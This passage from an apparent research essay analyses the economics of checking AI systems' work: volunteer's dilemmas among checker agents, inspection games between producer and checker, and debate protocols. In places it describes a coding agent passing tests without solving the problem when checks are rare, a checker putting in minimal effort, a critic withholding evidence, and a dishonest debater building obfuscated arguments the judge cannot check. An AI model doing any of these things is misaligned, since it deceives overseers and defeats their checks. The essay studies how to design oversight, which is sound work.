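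P(nobody checks) = (c/πB)^(n/(n−1))

With a flaw rate of 10% and a cost equal to 2% of B, c/πB is 0.2:

| Number of agents | Chance that each checks | Average number of checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.60 | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 1.66 | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 1.64 | 17% |
| 50 | 3% | 1.62 | 19% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody checks approaches 20%. The average number of checks is nearly the same for any group of two or more agents, but in a larger group the checks more often fall on the same output, so more outputs go unchecked. Diekmann remarks on how little agents gain in this equilibrium. Each agent expects πB − c, the same as if it always checked, so it gains nothing from the presence of others.

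The result changes somewhat when checks can miss. If each check has a detection rate d and misses are independent, the same reasoning gives the chance that an existing flaw escapes everyone:

P(flaw escapes) = (c/πdB)^(n/(n−1))

With d = 80%, a single agent always checks and misses 20% of flaws. Two agents together miss only about 6%, because the second catches most of what the first overlooks. But five agents miss 18%, and groups of eight or more miss more than a single agent would. Copies of one model probably overlook many of the same flaws, so adding a second copy is likely to help less than this calculation suggests.

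People do better than the theory predicts. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) describes laboratory games in which each person volunteered less often in larger groups, as expected, but the chance that nobody volunteered fell. A model with some randomness in people's choices was enough to explain this. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) found that between 15% and 36% of people wanted to be the one who helped even if someone else would, depending on the cost and on whether they got public credit. Agents trained hard to maximise their own reward have little reason to show either pattern.

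Copies of one model may have another way to solve this problem. Diekmann considers *superrationality*, in which players who reason identically choose whatever would be best if they all chose it. With five agents and the numbers above, the chance that nobody checks would fall from 13% to about 2%. Diekmann objects that this choice is not an equilibrium, because each player would still gain by checking less. A trainer can make it one by rewarding each copy with the group's total payoff instead of its own.

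### Does sharing findings leave everyone better informed?

Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026), in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, study a similar problem in which the checkers have different costs. A sender gives an audience of n receivers some evidence, and each receiver can pay to learn the truth before acting. Any receiver's finding reaches everyone else with probability ρ. Let s be the probability that a receiver would inspect if it couldn't learn from others. The probability p that it actually inspects then satisfies

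p = s(1 − ρp)ⁿ⁻¹

because its own inspection is useful only if nobody else's finding arrives. Suppose there are two receivers, and each would inspect 80% of the time on its own. If all findings are shared, each inspects only 44% of the time and learns the truth 69% of the time, so sharing leaves them less informed on average. It makes them better off all the same, because they spend less on inspecting. For two receivers and fixed evidence from the sender, full sharing reduces what they learn whenever s is above about 62%. An overseer who mainly wants flaws found should therefore not judge a sharing scheme by whether the checkers like it.

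In very large audiences, Lukyanov and Safaryan's result is the opposite of Diekmann's. Nearly everyone learns the truth, and the average number of inspections keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the audience's size. The results differ because Lukyanov and Safaryan spread inspection costs evenly from zero upwards, so a large group almost always includes someone who can inspect at near-zero cost. They note that a minimum cost above zero could change the result. Adding checkers is therefore more promising if some of them already have the relevant code in context than if all are copies paying the same price per token.

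They also let the sender respond to being checked. Under some conditions, easier inspection leads the sender to provide less evidence. Receivers then inspect more often and still end up less informed. An AI system that can choose how much of its work to explain might react the same way.

The effect of sharing also depends on how hard the facts are to find. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (Ginzburg, 2025) models voters who look up facts and pass them on, and finds that each voter searches less when voters have more connections. More people still learn the truth when the facts are easy, meaning that searchers tend to find them quickly or not at all. But fewer people learn facts that usually take a lot of work to find. Sharing is thus most likely to leave fewer people informed about subtle flaws, which most need several checkers.

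### Sealed reports, credit and delay

Diekmann concludes that only free communication definitively resolves the dilemma. Checkers who can talk can appoint one of themselves, and a developer that owns all the checkers can appoint one itself. Independent companies may find this harder, but the experiment by Bergstrom and colleagues suggests a way. Participants could volunteer without knowing whether anyone else had, and only the first volunteer paid. An overseer could ask all the agents at once whether they are willing to check, then pick one volunteer at random. Agents volunteer more often under this rule because a volunteer may not have to do the check. With five agents and the numbers in the table, the chance that nobody checks falls from 13% to about 4%, and no work is duplicated.

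Sealed simultaneous reports solve the separate problem of agents waiting to see what others find. Each agent submits its report before seeing any other, and the overseer pays it only for flaws it names itself. If that payment covers the expected cost, every agent checks. This can waste a lot of effort. In the running example, a second checker adds only a fifth as many flaws as the first finds, at the same cost.

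Sealing orders does not prevent free-riding in a market if orders can depend on the price. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, uninformed traders never see anyone else's order, but they can still free-ride because they decide how much to buy at each possible price. A batch auction collects orders over a short interval and fills them all at one price. This removes the advantage of being a millisecond faster, but it prevents free-riding only if traders must also commit to fixed quantities.

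An overseer can instead give credit only to the first finder. Chen and colleagues simulated markets on whether datasets would be released, with an agent paid to monitor the evidence. When paid for each report instead of for new evidence, the agent flooded the record with repeats, and wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world. Paying for new evidence also increased the reward for skill. Traders represented by Claude Sonnet earned 12.5 more per episode than those represented by the weaker Haiku, compared with 2.9 more under payment per report. Chen and colleagues add that agreement among copies of one agent should count as a single source.

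Credit for being first can cause a race. Suppose a flaw exists with probability π, each check costs c and never misses, and the first finder wins a prize M. If k agents check and each is equally likely to be first, each expects πM/k − c, so agents have a reason to join until k reaches πM/c. If πM is five times c, five agents check when one would be enough, and their costs use up the whole expected prize. If πM is between c and 2c, only one agent can check without expecting a loss, and identical agents must still settle which of them it will be. Whoever sets the prize therefore needs to know both the flaw rate and the cost of checking. Shavell and van Ypersele, in *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights*, point to the same difficulty when governments pay inventors directly instead of granting them patents.

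Delayed disclosure lets a finder profit before the news spreads. In the compulsory bet of the running example, an investigator expected to win 14.4 cents for each claim it traded at the old price. To recover $15, the low end of Anthropic's range for the average cost of a code review, it would have to trade about 104 claims before the price moved, and someone would have to bear the loss. Until disclosure, users remain exposed to the flaw and other agents may pay to find it again. In a bug bounty, the organiser can reduce this duplication by announcing which part of the code a finder has claimed. In a market on whether any flaw exists, that announcement would give away the finding. But as Hirshleifer observed, a speculator who has finished trading wants the news to get out, so the delay only has to last until the finder has finished trading.

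## Why does checking decline as flaws become rare?

In the running example, the flaw rate is 10% however often anyone checks. But the agent that produces the work may have some control over how often it is flawed. For instance, a coding agent can save effort by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, and whether this is worthwhile for the agent depends on how likely anyone is to notice. Checking, in turn, is worthwhile only if there are flaws to find. Economists study this mutual dependence with the *inspection game*.

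### The inspection game

The standard version, which Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, set out, has citizens who may commit a crime and inspectors who may look for one. It needs few changes to fit a producer and a checker. The producer decides whether to leave a hidden flaw in a piece of work, which gains it g. At the same time, the checker decides whether to investigate, with cost c and detection rate d as before. If it finds a flaw, it earns a reward b and the producer pays a penalty F. Their average payoffs are:

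| | Producer leaves a flaw | Producer leaves no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Checker investigates | Checker db − c, producer g − dF | Checker −c, producer 0 |
| Checker does nothing | Checker 0, producer g | Checker 0, producer 0 |

Assume that db is greater than c, so the checker gains by investigating work that certainly has a flaw. Assume also that dF is greater than g, so the producer loses by leaving a flaw in work that the checker will certainly investigate. Then no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. If the checker always investigates, the producer leaves no flaws. The checker can then save c by stopping, but once it stops, the producer does better by leaving flaws, and the checker gains by investigating again.

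In equilibrium both agents therefore randomise, and an agent will only randomise between two options that pay equally well. For the checker, this means

πdb − c = 0, so π = c/(db)

For the producer, if r is the probability that the checker investigates, it means

g − rdF = 0, so r = g/(dF)

With b = 20c and d = 80%, the flaw rate settles at 6.25%. If the penalty is five times the gain, the checker investigates 25% of the work.

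This calculation assumes that the checker can't profit from false alarms. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, points out that a checker may allege an error without having searched for one. If false alarms carried no fine, a checker could flag every piece of work unread and collect an average of 0.0625 × 20c = 1.25c per piece. To prevent this, the fine for a false alarm must be more than about 1.33c.

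### Harsher penalties, less checking

The producer's flaw rate and the checker's checking rate each depend only on the other party's payoffs. So if a designer doubles the producer's penalty from five to ten times the gain, the flaw rate stays at 6.25% while the checking rate halves to 12.5%. If the flaw rate fell, investigating would become unprofitable, checking would stop, and the producer would go back to leaving flaws. Users end up slightly worse off, because the share of work that reaches them with an undetected flaw, π(1 − rd), rises from 5% to about 5.6%.

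If the checker's reward is doubled instead, the flaw rate halves to about 3.1% and the checking rate stays at 25%. But no finite reward brings the flaw rate to zero if checking has a cost and the checker is rewarded only for catching flaws, because checking flawless work would earn nothing.

People only partly follow this logic. In Rauhut (2009), *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, 196 subjects played as inspectors or as "inspectees" who could steal money from each other. Harsher punishment reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but it also reduced theft, contrary to the theory. Rauhut (2015), *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, raised the inspectors' rewards in a second experiment with 200 subjects. Theft fell, as predicted, but inspection also rose. In both experiments, players responded to their own incentives as well as to the behavior they expected from their opponents.

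AI agents that learn by trial and error may not settle at the equilibrium either. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulate players who copy more successful peers. In very large populations, the crime and inspection rates circle the equilibrium without settling there. In smaller ones, chance eventually eliminates one of the strategies, and crime is more likely to be eliminated when the penalty is high or barely above the gain from crime than when it is in between. Penalties therefore regain some effect on crime, but this depends on players only copying each other, so that a crime nobody commits any more never returns, whereas a model in training could rediscover an old shortcut.

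One of their cases is more worrying for oversight. When there are very few inspectors and crime starts out too rare to make inspection worthwhile, the population ends up consisting entirely of criminals. The inspectors adjust faster, so they stop inspecting while crime is still rare, and crime then spreads unchecked.

### The verifier's dilemma

Blockchain researchers have met this problem in working systems. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain. Some of these computers, called miners, race to add the next block of transactions and earn a reward if they win. They are also supposed to verify the blocks that others add, but nobody pays them for it. A miner that stops to verify falls behind in the race, but one that doesn't risks building on an invalid block, which the other miners will reject. *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (Luu, Teutsch and colleagues,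 2015) called this the *verifier's dilemma*.

On 4 July 2015, Bitcoin's ledger split into two versions. According to an alert that Wilcox (2015) cites in a message to Bitcoin developers, the invalid version persisted because a large share of miners had been building on blocks without verifying them.

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at the blockchain company Offchain Labs, has argued that paying checkers for each error they find fails when the system works well. A forum post, *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard*, summarizes the argument: "If cops are paid per crime solved, there will be no police." When police deter crime, they lose the income from solving it. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, likewise observe that a bug bounty motivates only a checker that has some reason to expect a bug.

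In *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, Mamageishvili and Felten (2023) model the argument as an inspection game in an optimistic rollup, a system that processes transactions off the main blockchain and accepts the results unless someone challenges them in time. An asserter posts a result along with a deposit. A checker wins the deposit if it proves the result false, but loses its own stake if it lets a false result through.

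A checker who catches a producer cheating therefore wins the producer's deposit. A larger deposit still reduces checking, but it also reduces cheating because the checker stands to win more. In one of their examples, a check costs $1, a successful cheat steals $1 billion, the deposit is $1 million and the checker's stake is $100,000. In equilibrium, the producer cheats about once in 1.1 million claims and succeeds less than once in a billion claims. The expected loss is still about 91 cents per claim, nearly the cost of a check.

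Cheating is this rare because the prize is a million times the cost of checking. Reviewing code costs more. At $15 a review, the low end of Anthropic's range, and with a detection rate of 80%, reviewers would have to earn $1,875 for each flaw they catch to keep deliberate flaws down to 1%.

### Committing to a checking rate

Both players in the inspection game choose at the same time, so the producer knows that the checker would cut back if flaws became rare. A checker does much better if it can commit to a checking rate in advance. According to *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), which extends a result Maschler published in 1966, an inspector that commits to a random schedule inspects exactly as often as before, but the inspected party now complies. In the example, if the checker commits to investigating just over 25% of the work, the producer can expect to lose from every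 deliberate flaw, so the flaw rate falls from 6.25% to zero with practically no extra checking.

Commitment also makes harsh penalties useful again. The checking rate needed to deter the producer is still g/(dF), so doubling the penalty halves the checking required. Flaws don't return, because the checker can't check less when there are none.

The effect of commitment depends on who makes it. Von Stengel's inspector would rather see no violation than catch one, but a checker paid only for catches would rather catch one. If that checker could commit to a checking rate, it would choose slightly less than 25%, so that the producer would leave a flaw in every piece of work. It would then earn almost 0.25 × (16c − c) = 3.75c per piece, whereas in the original equilibrium it earns nothing on average. The overseer should therefore set the rate, and should pay for checks as well as catches, since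 successful deterrence produces no catches.

Paying for checks creates a new problem, because a checker can take the money and barely look. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that sees only how many offenders its monitor detects. If the monitor reports none, there may have been none to find, or the monitor may have hardly tried. When several levels of effort would produce the same reports, the authority can get only the lowest of them. Similarly, a developer can easily program its system to send a random 26% of code changes for review, but this doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will search hard enough to reach the 80% detection rate that the calculation depends on.

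Committing to random checks can also require frequent checking when the gain from cheating is large. In Landis's model, a caught cheat loses both its deposit, s, and its gain from cheating, z, so the probability of a check must exceed z/(z + s) to deter cheating. If the gain is 24 times the deposit, as in one of Landis's examples, that probability must exceed 96%, and random checking saves very little.

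### When the flaws are accidental

Many of the flaws in AI systems' work are ordinary mistakes. If the producer is already doing its best and doesn't know where its flaws are, the threat of a check doesn't lower the flaw rate. The checker investigates everything if the rate is above the same 6.25% threshold, and nothing if it is below.

With a flaw rate of 10%, an investigation earns 0.08 × 20c = 1.6c on average and costs c, so the checker investigates every change, and 2% of changes reach users with an undetected flaw. If the producer improves until only 5% of its changes have flaws, an investigation earns 0.8c on average. The checker then stops investigating, and all of the flawed 5% reach users. Users are worse off than at the start, and the flaw rate would have to fall below 2% for them to be better off. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) finds a similar jump in a model where people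 working with an AI assistant stop exerting any effort once it is proficient enough.

A producer may make honest mistakes and take deliberate shortcuts. If honest mistakes alone put the flaw rate above 6.25%, the checker investigates everything, and shortcuts aren't worthwhile. If they put it at 4%, the checker would have no reason to investigate, so the producer can add shortcuts until the total reaches 6.25%. Reducing honest mistakes therefore lets the producer take more shortcuts, unless something else gives the checker a reason to investigate, such as flaws that the overseer has planted.

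### What it costs to keep people vigilant

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School study the case where flaws are accidental and a person checks for them. They find that the more reliable an AI system becomes, the more a firm must pay to keep people checking it, a result they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational firm might instead delay adopting the better system, let the AI run unsupervised and accept some failures, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

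*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. In its model, a worker receives an AI system's answer and decides how hard to check it, and the employer sees only whether the submitted answer is right. A worker who does nothing still submits a right answer whenever the AI is right. If pay is proportional to the number of right answers and the worker doesn't mind risk, the expected pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/π, where π is the AI's error rate. Other payment rules may require less, since the paper's lower bound for them grows only with the logarithm of 1/π when workers don't mind risk. But the pay still rises without limit as errors disappear. This also holds for spot checks and comparisons between workers if they reveal only whether answers are right.

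These results depend on what the employer can see. An employer that rewards right answers pays mostly for answers the AI got right by itself. One that can tell when a worker has corrected an error can pay for corrections alone. The smallest reward that makes checking worthwhile is c/(πd) in either case, but the total bill is very different. With d = 80%:

| Flaw rate | Smallest reward | Expected pay per answer, rewarding every right answer | Expected pay per answer, rewarding only corrections |
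|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5c | about 12c | c |
| 1% | 125c | about 125c | c |
| 0.1% | 1,250c | about 1,250c | c |

The last column assumes a worker who will work unpaid for a small chance of a large prize. Most people would want extra pay for the risk. Large prizes also tempt a producer and a checker to stage errors and share the proceeds. Mamageishvili and Felten mention that rollups in practice destroy part of a forfeited deposit, so that nobody can cheat and then win back the whole fine by reporting themselves.

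The Wharton summary also recommends AI systems that are predictably weak at some tasks and strong at others. In the running example, suppose that 5% of changes have flaws overall, but the rate is 21% in a recognisable fifth of changes, such as those that touch passwords, and 1% in the rest. Investigating the risky fifth then earns about 3.4c per change, well above its cost. The share of changes that reach users with an undetected flaw falls from 5% to about 1.6%, although the producer is no more reliable overall.

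### Do AI checkers lose interest too?

The same comparison between πdb and c applies to an AI checker, unless its training reduces c to zero. It also applies to an owner who pays for each review and may cancel the reviews if they repeatedly find no flaws.

The rising wage bill is mostly a problem with human checkers. Yin and colleagues assume that pay can't be negative and that the employer has a budget, but in training a reward is only a number. A developer can make it 1,250 times larger at no expense, or subtract reward for every flaw the checker misses. But with a flaw rate of 0.1%, an agent that investigates everything still finds a flaw only about once in 1,250 attempts, so training may need a great many attempts before it reliably favours investigating.

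People also lose the ability to check. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models workers whose skills fade when they leave the work to AI and who relearn mainly by handling its failures. The more reliable the AI, the larger the share of cases they must work through themselves to stay competent. In the model, that share is more than nine in ten for radiologists. This conclusion doesn't apply to AI checkers, because their weights don't degrade between reviews, except perhaps when developers keep training a checker on work with almost no flaws.

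In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters review nearly 8,000 résumés with the help of AI systems of differing quality. According to Collins's *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse AI stayed more alert and improved with practice. This fits the theory that people check less when they gain less from checking, but the recruiters may instead have come to trust a good tool. For AI checkers, a larger reward for catching flaws would address weak incentives but might do little about excessive trust.

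## Does a zero-sum debate pay the debaters to look?

In the inspection game, the designer set the checker's reward for catching a flaw. In a debate, the critic's reward for finding a flaw is the difference between winning and losing, and the defender loses whatever the critic gains. Whether this reward is enough to make the critic search depends on how much effort the search takes, which the original theory of debate leaves out.

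### Where the theory assumes that search is free

Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters play optimally, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof allows the debaters unlimited computing power.

One of their examples shows how much computation this assumption leaves out. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2¹⁰⁰, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her figure for one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again says which part has the wrong count, and after about 100 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and test whether that number is prime. But Bob has to know which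 half is wrong, which would take him on the order of 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a quadrillion, with the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite, and the rules don't count those steps against him.

Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and say that no practical system will play optimally, but later theory still assumed that search takes no effort. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) define a debate game in which both debaters see the complete state of the world at the start and only choose which facts to reveal. In the simplest version, the judge will hear at most 2N facts, and the debate reaches the truth whenever the answer depends on at most N of them, because either debater can reveal them all unaided. Kovařík and Carey mention debaters with imperfect information as a possible extension. When a flaw is hidden, both debaters start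 out uninformed, and at least one must work to become informed.

### What the critic gains by investigating

Suppose that a defender argues that a code change is sound and a critic argues that it has a flaw. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. The judge sides with the defender unless the critic shows a flaw, and for now let the judge recognise every real flaw and reject every invented one. A critic that doesn't investigate then always gets −1. A critic that investigates finds a flaw with probability πd, so before costs it expects

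πd × 1 + (1 − πd) × (−1) = 2πd − 1

Investigating is therefore worth 2πd, and the critic should do it if c is smaller than that. In the running example, this is 2 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.16. If only 1% of changes had a flaw, it would be 0.016. A critic with c = 0.05 would investigate in the first case but not the second, and would break even at a flaw rate of about 3.1%. The break-even rate is the threshold c/(db) from the inspection game with b = 2, so a defender that can choose how many flaws to leave would tend towards it.

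The 2 in the formula is the gap between the rewards for winning and losing. If both rewards are multiplied by a reward scale K, the gain from investigating becomes 2Kπd, so at a flaw rate of 1% the critic would investigate once K exceeded about 3.1. Rewards that depend on the share of the judge's votes tend to narrow the gap. If a real finding raised the critic's reward from 0.25 to 1 under the voting scheme of Kenton and colleagues, investigating would be worth 0.75πd, or 0.06.

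Real judges make mistakes. Let v be the probability that the judge accepts a real flaw, and u the probability that the judge accepts an objection with nothing behind it. A critic that finds nothing can still object, so investigating is now worth

2πd(v − u)

This assumes that unsupported objections do equally well against sound and flawed work. If v is 90% and u is 50%, the gain falls from 0.16 to 0.064. When the judge favored long critiques in Kenton and colleagues' early runs, both probabilities were close to 1, so the critic gained almost nothing by investigating. A more careful judge therefore reaches better verdicts and gives the critic a stronger reason to investigate.

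The defender gains from searching its own work only if the critic might investigate. Suppose the critic always investigates, and the defender can first search with the same detection rate and repair what it finds. If their misses are independent, the defender's search prevents its defeat with probability πd², so the search is worth 2πd², or 0.128.

As in the inspection game, these incentives can cycle. A defender that checks its own work leaves flaws in only 2% of changes, which reduces the critic's gain from investigating to 0.032. If the effort of investigating subtracts 0.05 from its payoff, the critic stops, and the defender then has no reason to check. Irving and colleagues worry about a similar cycle in training, in which both agents become honest, lose the ability to point out lies, and are then vulnerable when one starts lying again. They note that training against a pool of earlier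 opponents sometimes prevents this. But the cycle here can occur without either agent losing that ability, so the pool would also have to give the critic enough flawed work to make investigating worthwhile.

### Assigned sides, free choice and wasted effort

The critic in the running example loses most of its debates, and its expected reward is −0.84 before subtracting c even if it investigates. If it could stay out and receive zero, it would take part only when πd was above 50%, and the no-trade theorems would apply to it. A critic that has to play expects −0.84 − c if it investigates and −1 if it doesn't, so it does better by investigating when c is below 0.16, even though it still expects to lose.

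Who chooses the sides also matters. In their original rules, Irving and colleagues let each debater choose its own answer, and both may give the same one. They count this as a strength because nobody then earns a reward for fooling the judge. But for a proposed experiment in which people debate whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, they suggest assigning sides at random so that one person has to lie.

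When debaters choose their answers freely, a debater that hasn't found a flaw can say that the code is sound and hope for a draw. Suppose two debaters answer simultaneously. If only one of them has found a flaw, it gets 1 and the other gets −1, and otherwise each expects 0. Investigating then raises a debater's expected payoff by πd, or 0.08. This is half of what an assigned critic gains, because a debater that finds nothing now expects a draw instead of a defeat. If one debater answered second and could copy the first, the first would gain nothing by investigating.

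A debater gains 0.08 by investigating, whether or not its opponent does. If the opponent is idle, investigating gives the debater a chance of winning. If the opponent also investigates, that chance is smaller, but investigating also lowers the debater's chance of losing, which makes up the difference exactly. So the free-riding that weakens groups of checkers with a shared reward doesn't occur here.

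The agents may instead search too much. If c is below 0.08, both investigate, although the second search finds little that the first missed, and each averages −c instead of zero. If c is above 0.08, neither investigates, however much harm a flaw would do. The reward for winning is the same for a misspelled error message as for a back door, so the contest can produce too much effort on trivial flaws and too little on serious ones. An overseer can avoid the duplication by assigning one agent to be the critic, and can scale up the rewards when more is at stake.

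### Partisans and dissenters

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, give another reason to assign sides. They find that two partisans can be cheaper to motivate than one neutral investigator when the person paying for evidence sees only the final decision.

A simplified version of their model shows why. An overseer can loosen a security setting, tighten it or leave it alone. There may be evidence for loosening and evidence for tightening. Searching for either kind costs c and succeeds with probability x. If both searches succeed, the evidence cancels out and the overseer leaves the setting alone. The overseer can't fine anyone and can't tell who has searched.

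First, suppose that one neutral investigator is supposed to do both searches and receives a prize whenever the setting changes. Its second search may uncover evidence that cancels the first finding, and with it the prize. The second search raises the chance of a change from x to 2x(1 − x), an increase of only x(1 − 2x), so the prize must be at least

c / [x(1 − 2x)]

Now suppose that one advocate searches for evidence in favor of loosening, another for evidence in favor of tightening, and each receives a prize only if the decision goes its way. Each wins with probability x(1 − x), so the prize can be as low as

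c / [x(1 − x)]

If x is 20%, the neutral investigator needs a prize of about 8.3c and each advocate needs 6.25c. The overseer expects to pay about 2.7c with the neutral investigator and 2c with the advocates, and 2c is exactly what the two searches cost. The saving hardly matters in training, where rewards cost nothing. But if x is 50% or more, no prize will persuade the neutral investigator to make the second search, while a prize can still persuade the advocates to search.

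An overseer of AI agents often sees the evidence as well as the decision, and can pay for the evidence directly. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to cases where pay depends on the information provided, and also finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents. But rivalry does not always increase effort. Dur, an economist at Erasmus University Rotterdam, finds that competition makes political advisers less willing to produce information in a model.

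Partisans can also hide what they find. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, study an adviser and a decision-maker who want the same outcome but start with different priors. The adviser can work to find evidence, then show it or withhold it. Disagreement makes the adviser work harder, partly because the adviser expects the evidence to persuade the decision-maker. The adviser also wants to avoid having nothing to show, because the decision-maker would then suspect hidden evidence and move further from the adviser's view. But disagreement also leads the adviser to withhold evidence that supports the decision-maker's original view. Che and Kartik conclude that a decision-maker usually does best with an adviser who disagrees to some extent.

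An assigned critic resembles an adviser with an extreme opinion. If it runs forty tests and the code passes them all, it has a strong incentive to withhold the results, even though the overseer would want to know them. The defender has an incentive to report those results, but it may have to spend resources running the tests again.

### Flaws that neither debater can locate

So far, a critic who spent a fixed amount on searching had an 80% chance of finding a flaw. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater can reduce that chance to almost zero. In experiments with human debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, in which neither side can find the faulty step even though both know the conclusion is false.

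Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to anyone who could factor it. A quick test shows that it has prime factors, but finding them is far harder. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that there is no factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can then split each claim again. If only one path leads to the error, an opponent who guesses at ten successive splits has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. Even if the opponent is certain that there is a flaw, guessing adds only about 0.002 to its expected payoff in a debate with payoffs of 1 and −1.

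The honest debater can say that some step in a long argument is probably wrong without knowing which. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument, and the judge has trouble telling the two cases apart. Barnes and Christiano think this example could be handled, because a judge might learn that finding factors is hard. They were more troubled by physics, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying. To build one, a debater chooses a subclaim that should be true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats the process. They conclude that judges can rely on an argument only if a random search could test it, either because the argument is short or because it would take many errors to overturn it.

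Ordinary mistakes can also take a lot of work to find. Kenton and colleagues report that their critic often had to work out a mathematical answer on its own, which is much harder than spotting one faulty line. This removes some of the advantage that theorists had hoped for.

Barnes and Christiano also changed the payoffs. If an honest debater says that a claim is 98% likely and a liar says 99.99%, a judge who picks the better answer afterwards will favor the liar 98% of the time. They therefore scored stated probabilities with a proper scoring rule. To stop a liar from leading the debate in circles, they made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose which claim to discuss next. If neither is willing to, the debate ends. This rule further discourages investigation, because a critic with a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the flaw would not give up even 0.01 for the attempt.

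### Making the honest side's work affordable

Later protocols try to limit the work that an honest debater must do. In their proofs, the debater is efficient if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, or stays comparable to its opponent's work. A debater that pays for its own computation could still have to spend more to win than winning is worth to it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *doubly-efficient debate* in 2023. The defender writes out every step of an argument that a person could check, and the critic can stop the debate at any step it believes is wrong. The judge then examines only that step. Flaws can no longer go unnoticed in unwritten parts of the argument. An honest defender must produce the whole argument and an honest critic must go through it, so both do more work as the argument gets longer.

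This is practical only if a complete, human-checkable argument is short enough to write. For a coding agent, that argument would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, according to Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the human-checkable version can be impractically long even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. When steps depend on uncertain human judgments, the protocol also requires that small errors in the steps have little effect on the final answer, and the judge must sample the disputed judgment many times. The number of samples doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it is roughly 20 million or more based on the constants Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) give in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*.

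In *prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, the honest side can win without finding the flaw. The prover divides a claim into subclaims, and the estimator states how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one the human judge can settle.

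Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. Another such round reduces the error to 1 point. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error, so the reward is very small. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare this to reviewing a program whose author has put all the logic into one giant function. The program probably has many bugs, even if nobody can say where, so a reviewer can reasonably refuse to trust it. The overseer learns that the program is unreliable, but not which line to fix.

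The burden therefore shifts to the prover. An honest prover has to know the answer to every subclaim, and its argument has to be *stable*. This means that if the probability of each subclaim shifts by at most ε, the probability of the main claim shifts by at most ρε, where the constant ρ measures the argument's sensitivity. Suppose the main claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the supportive studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong to change the answer, so ρ is 4. For a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100. A dishonest prover can't gain from an unstable argument, but an honest prover whose argument is true but unstable also loses. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and a version dated July 2026 corrects the definition.

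Even stable arguments can leave the debaters with a weak incentive. Over m levels of argument, the proof guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρᵐ⁺¹, when the last round is worth up to 1. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/256, or about 0.004. To make lying clearly worse, the estimator must limit a dishonest prover's gains to well below 0.004. The bound on the estimator's work is proportional to the inverse square of that limit, so a limit of 0.001 multiplies the bound by a million. Each additional subclaim also multiplies it by more than eight. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the two sides' computation with each other, not with the reward, so a trainer who subtracted a penalty for computation would need to make the rewards very large.

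Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's account, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should change many people's minds about obfuscated arguments. The protocol does not solve her original examples, and its stability requirement excludes any argument in which small errors accumulate. Irving replied to another reader that the estimator needs the same knowledge as the prover. That condition plausibly holds when both are the same model, but it fails if the prover is much stronger.

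*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) goes a step further, with a critic that doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, or even estimate their probabilities. The critic first calculates the argument's sensitivity, ρ, and wins at once if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise it picks a subclaim at random, using odds derived from the argument's structure, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. Suppose Alice says 66 of 99 published papers support her claim, when in fact most do not. At least 17 of those 66 subclaims must be false, so a random pick finds a false one about a quarter of the time. If she says 50 of 99 support it, a single false subclaim could change the result, and the critic can win by pointing this out instead of having to check all 50.

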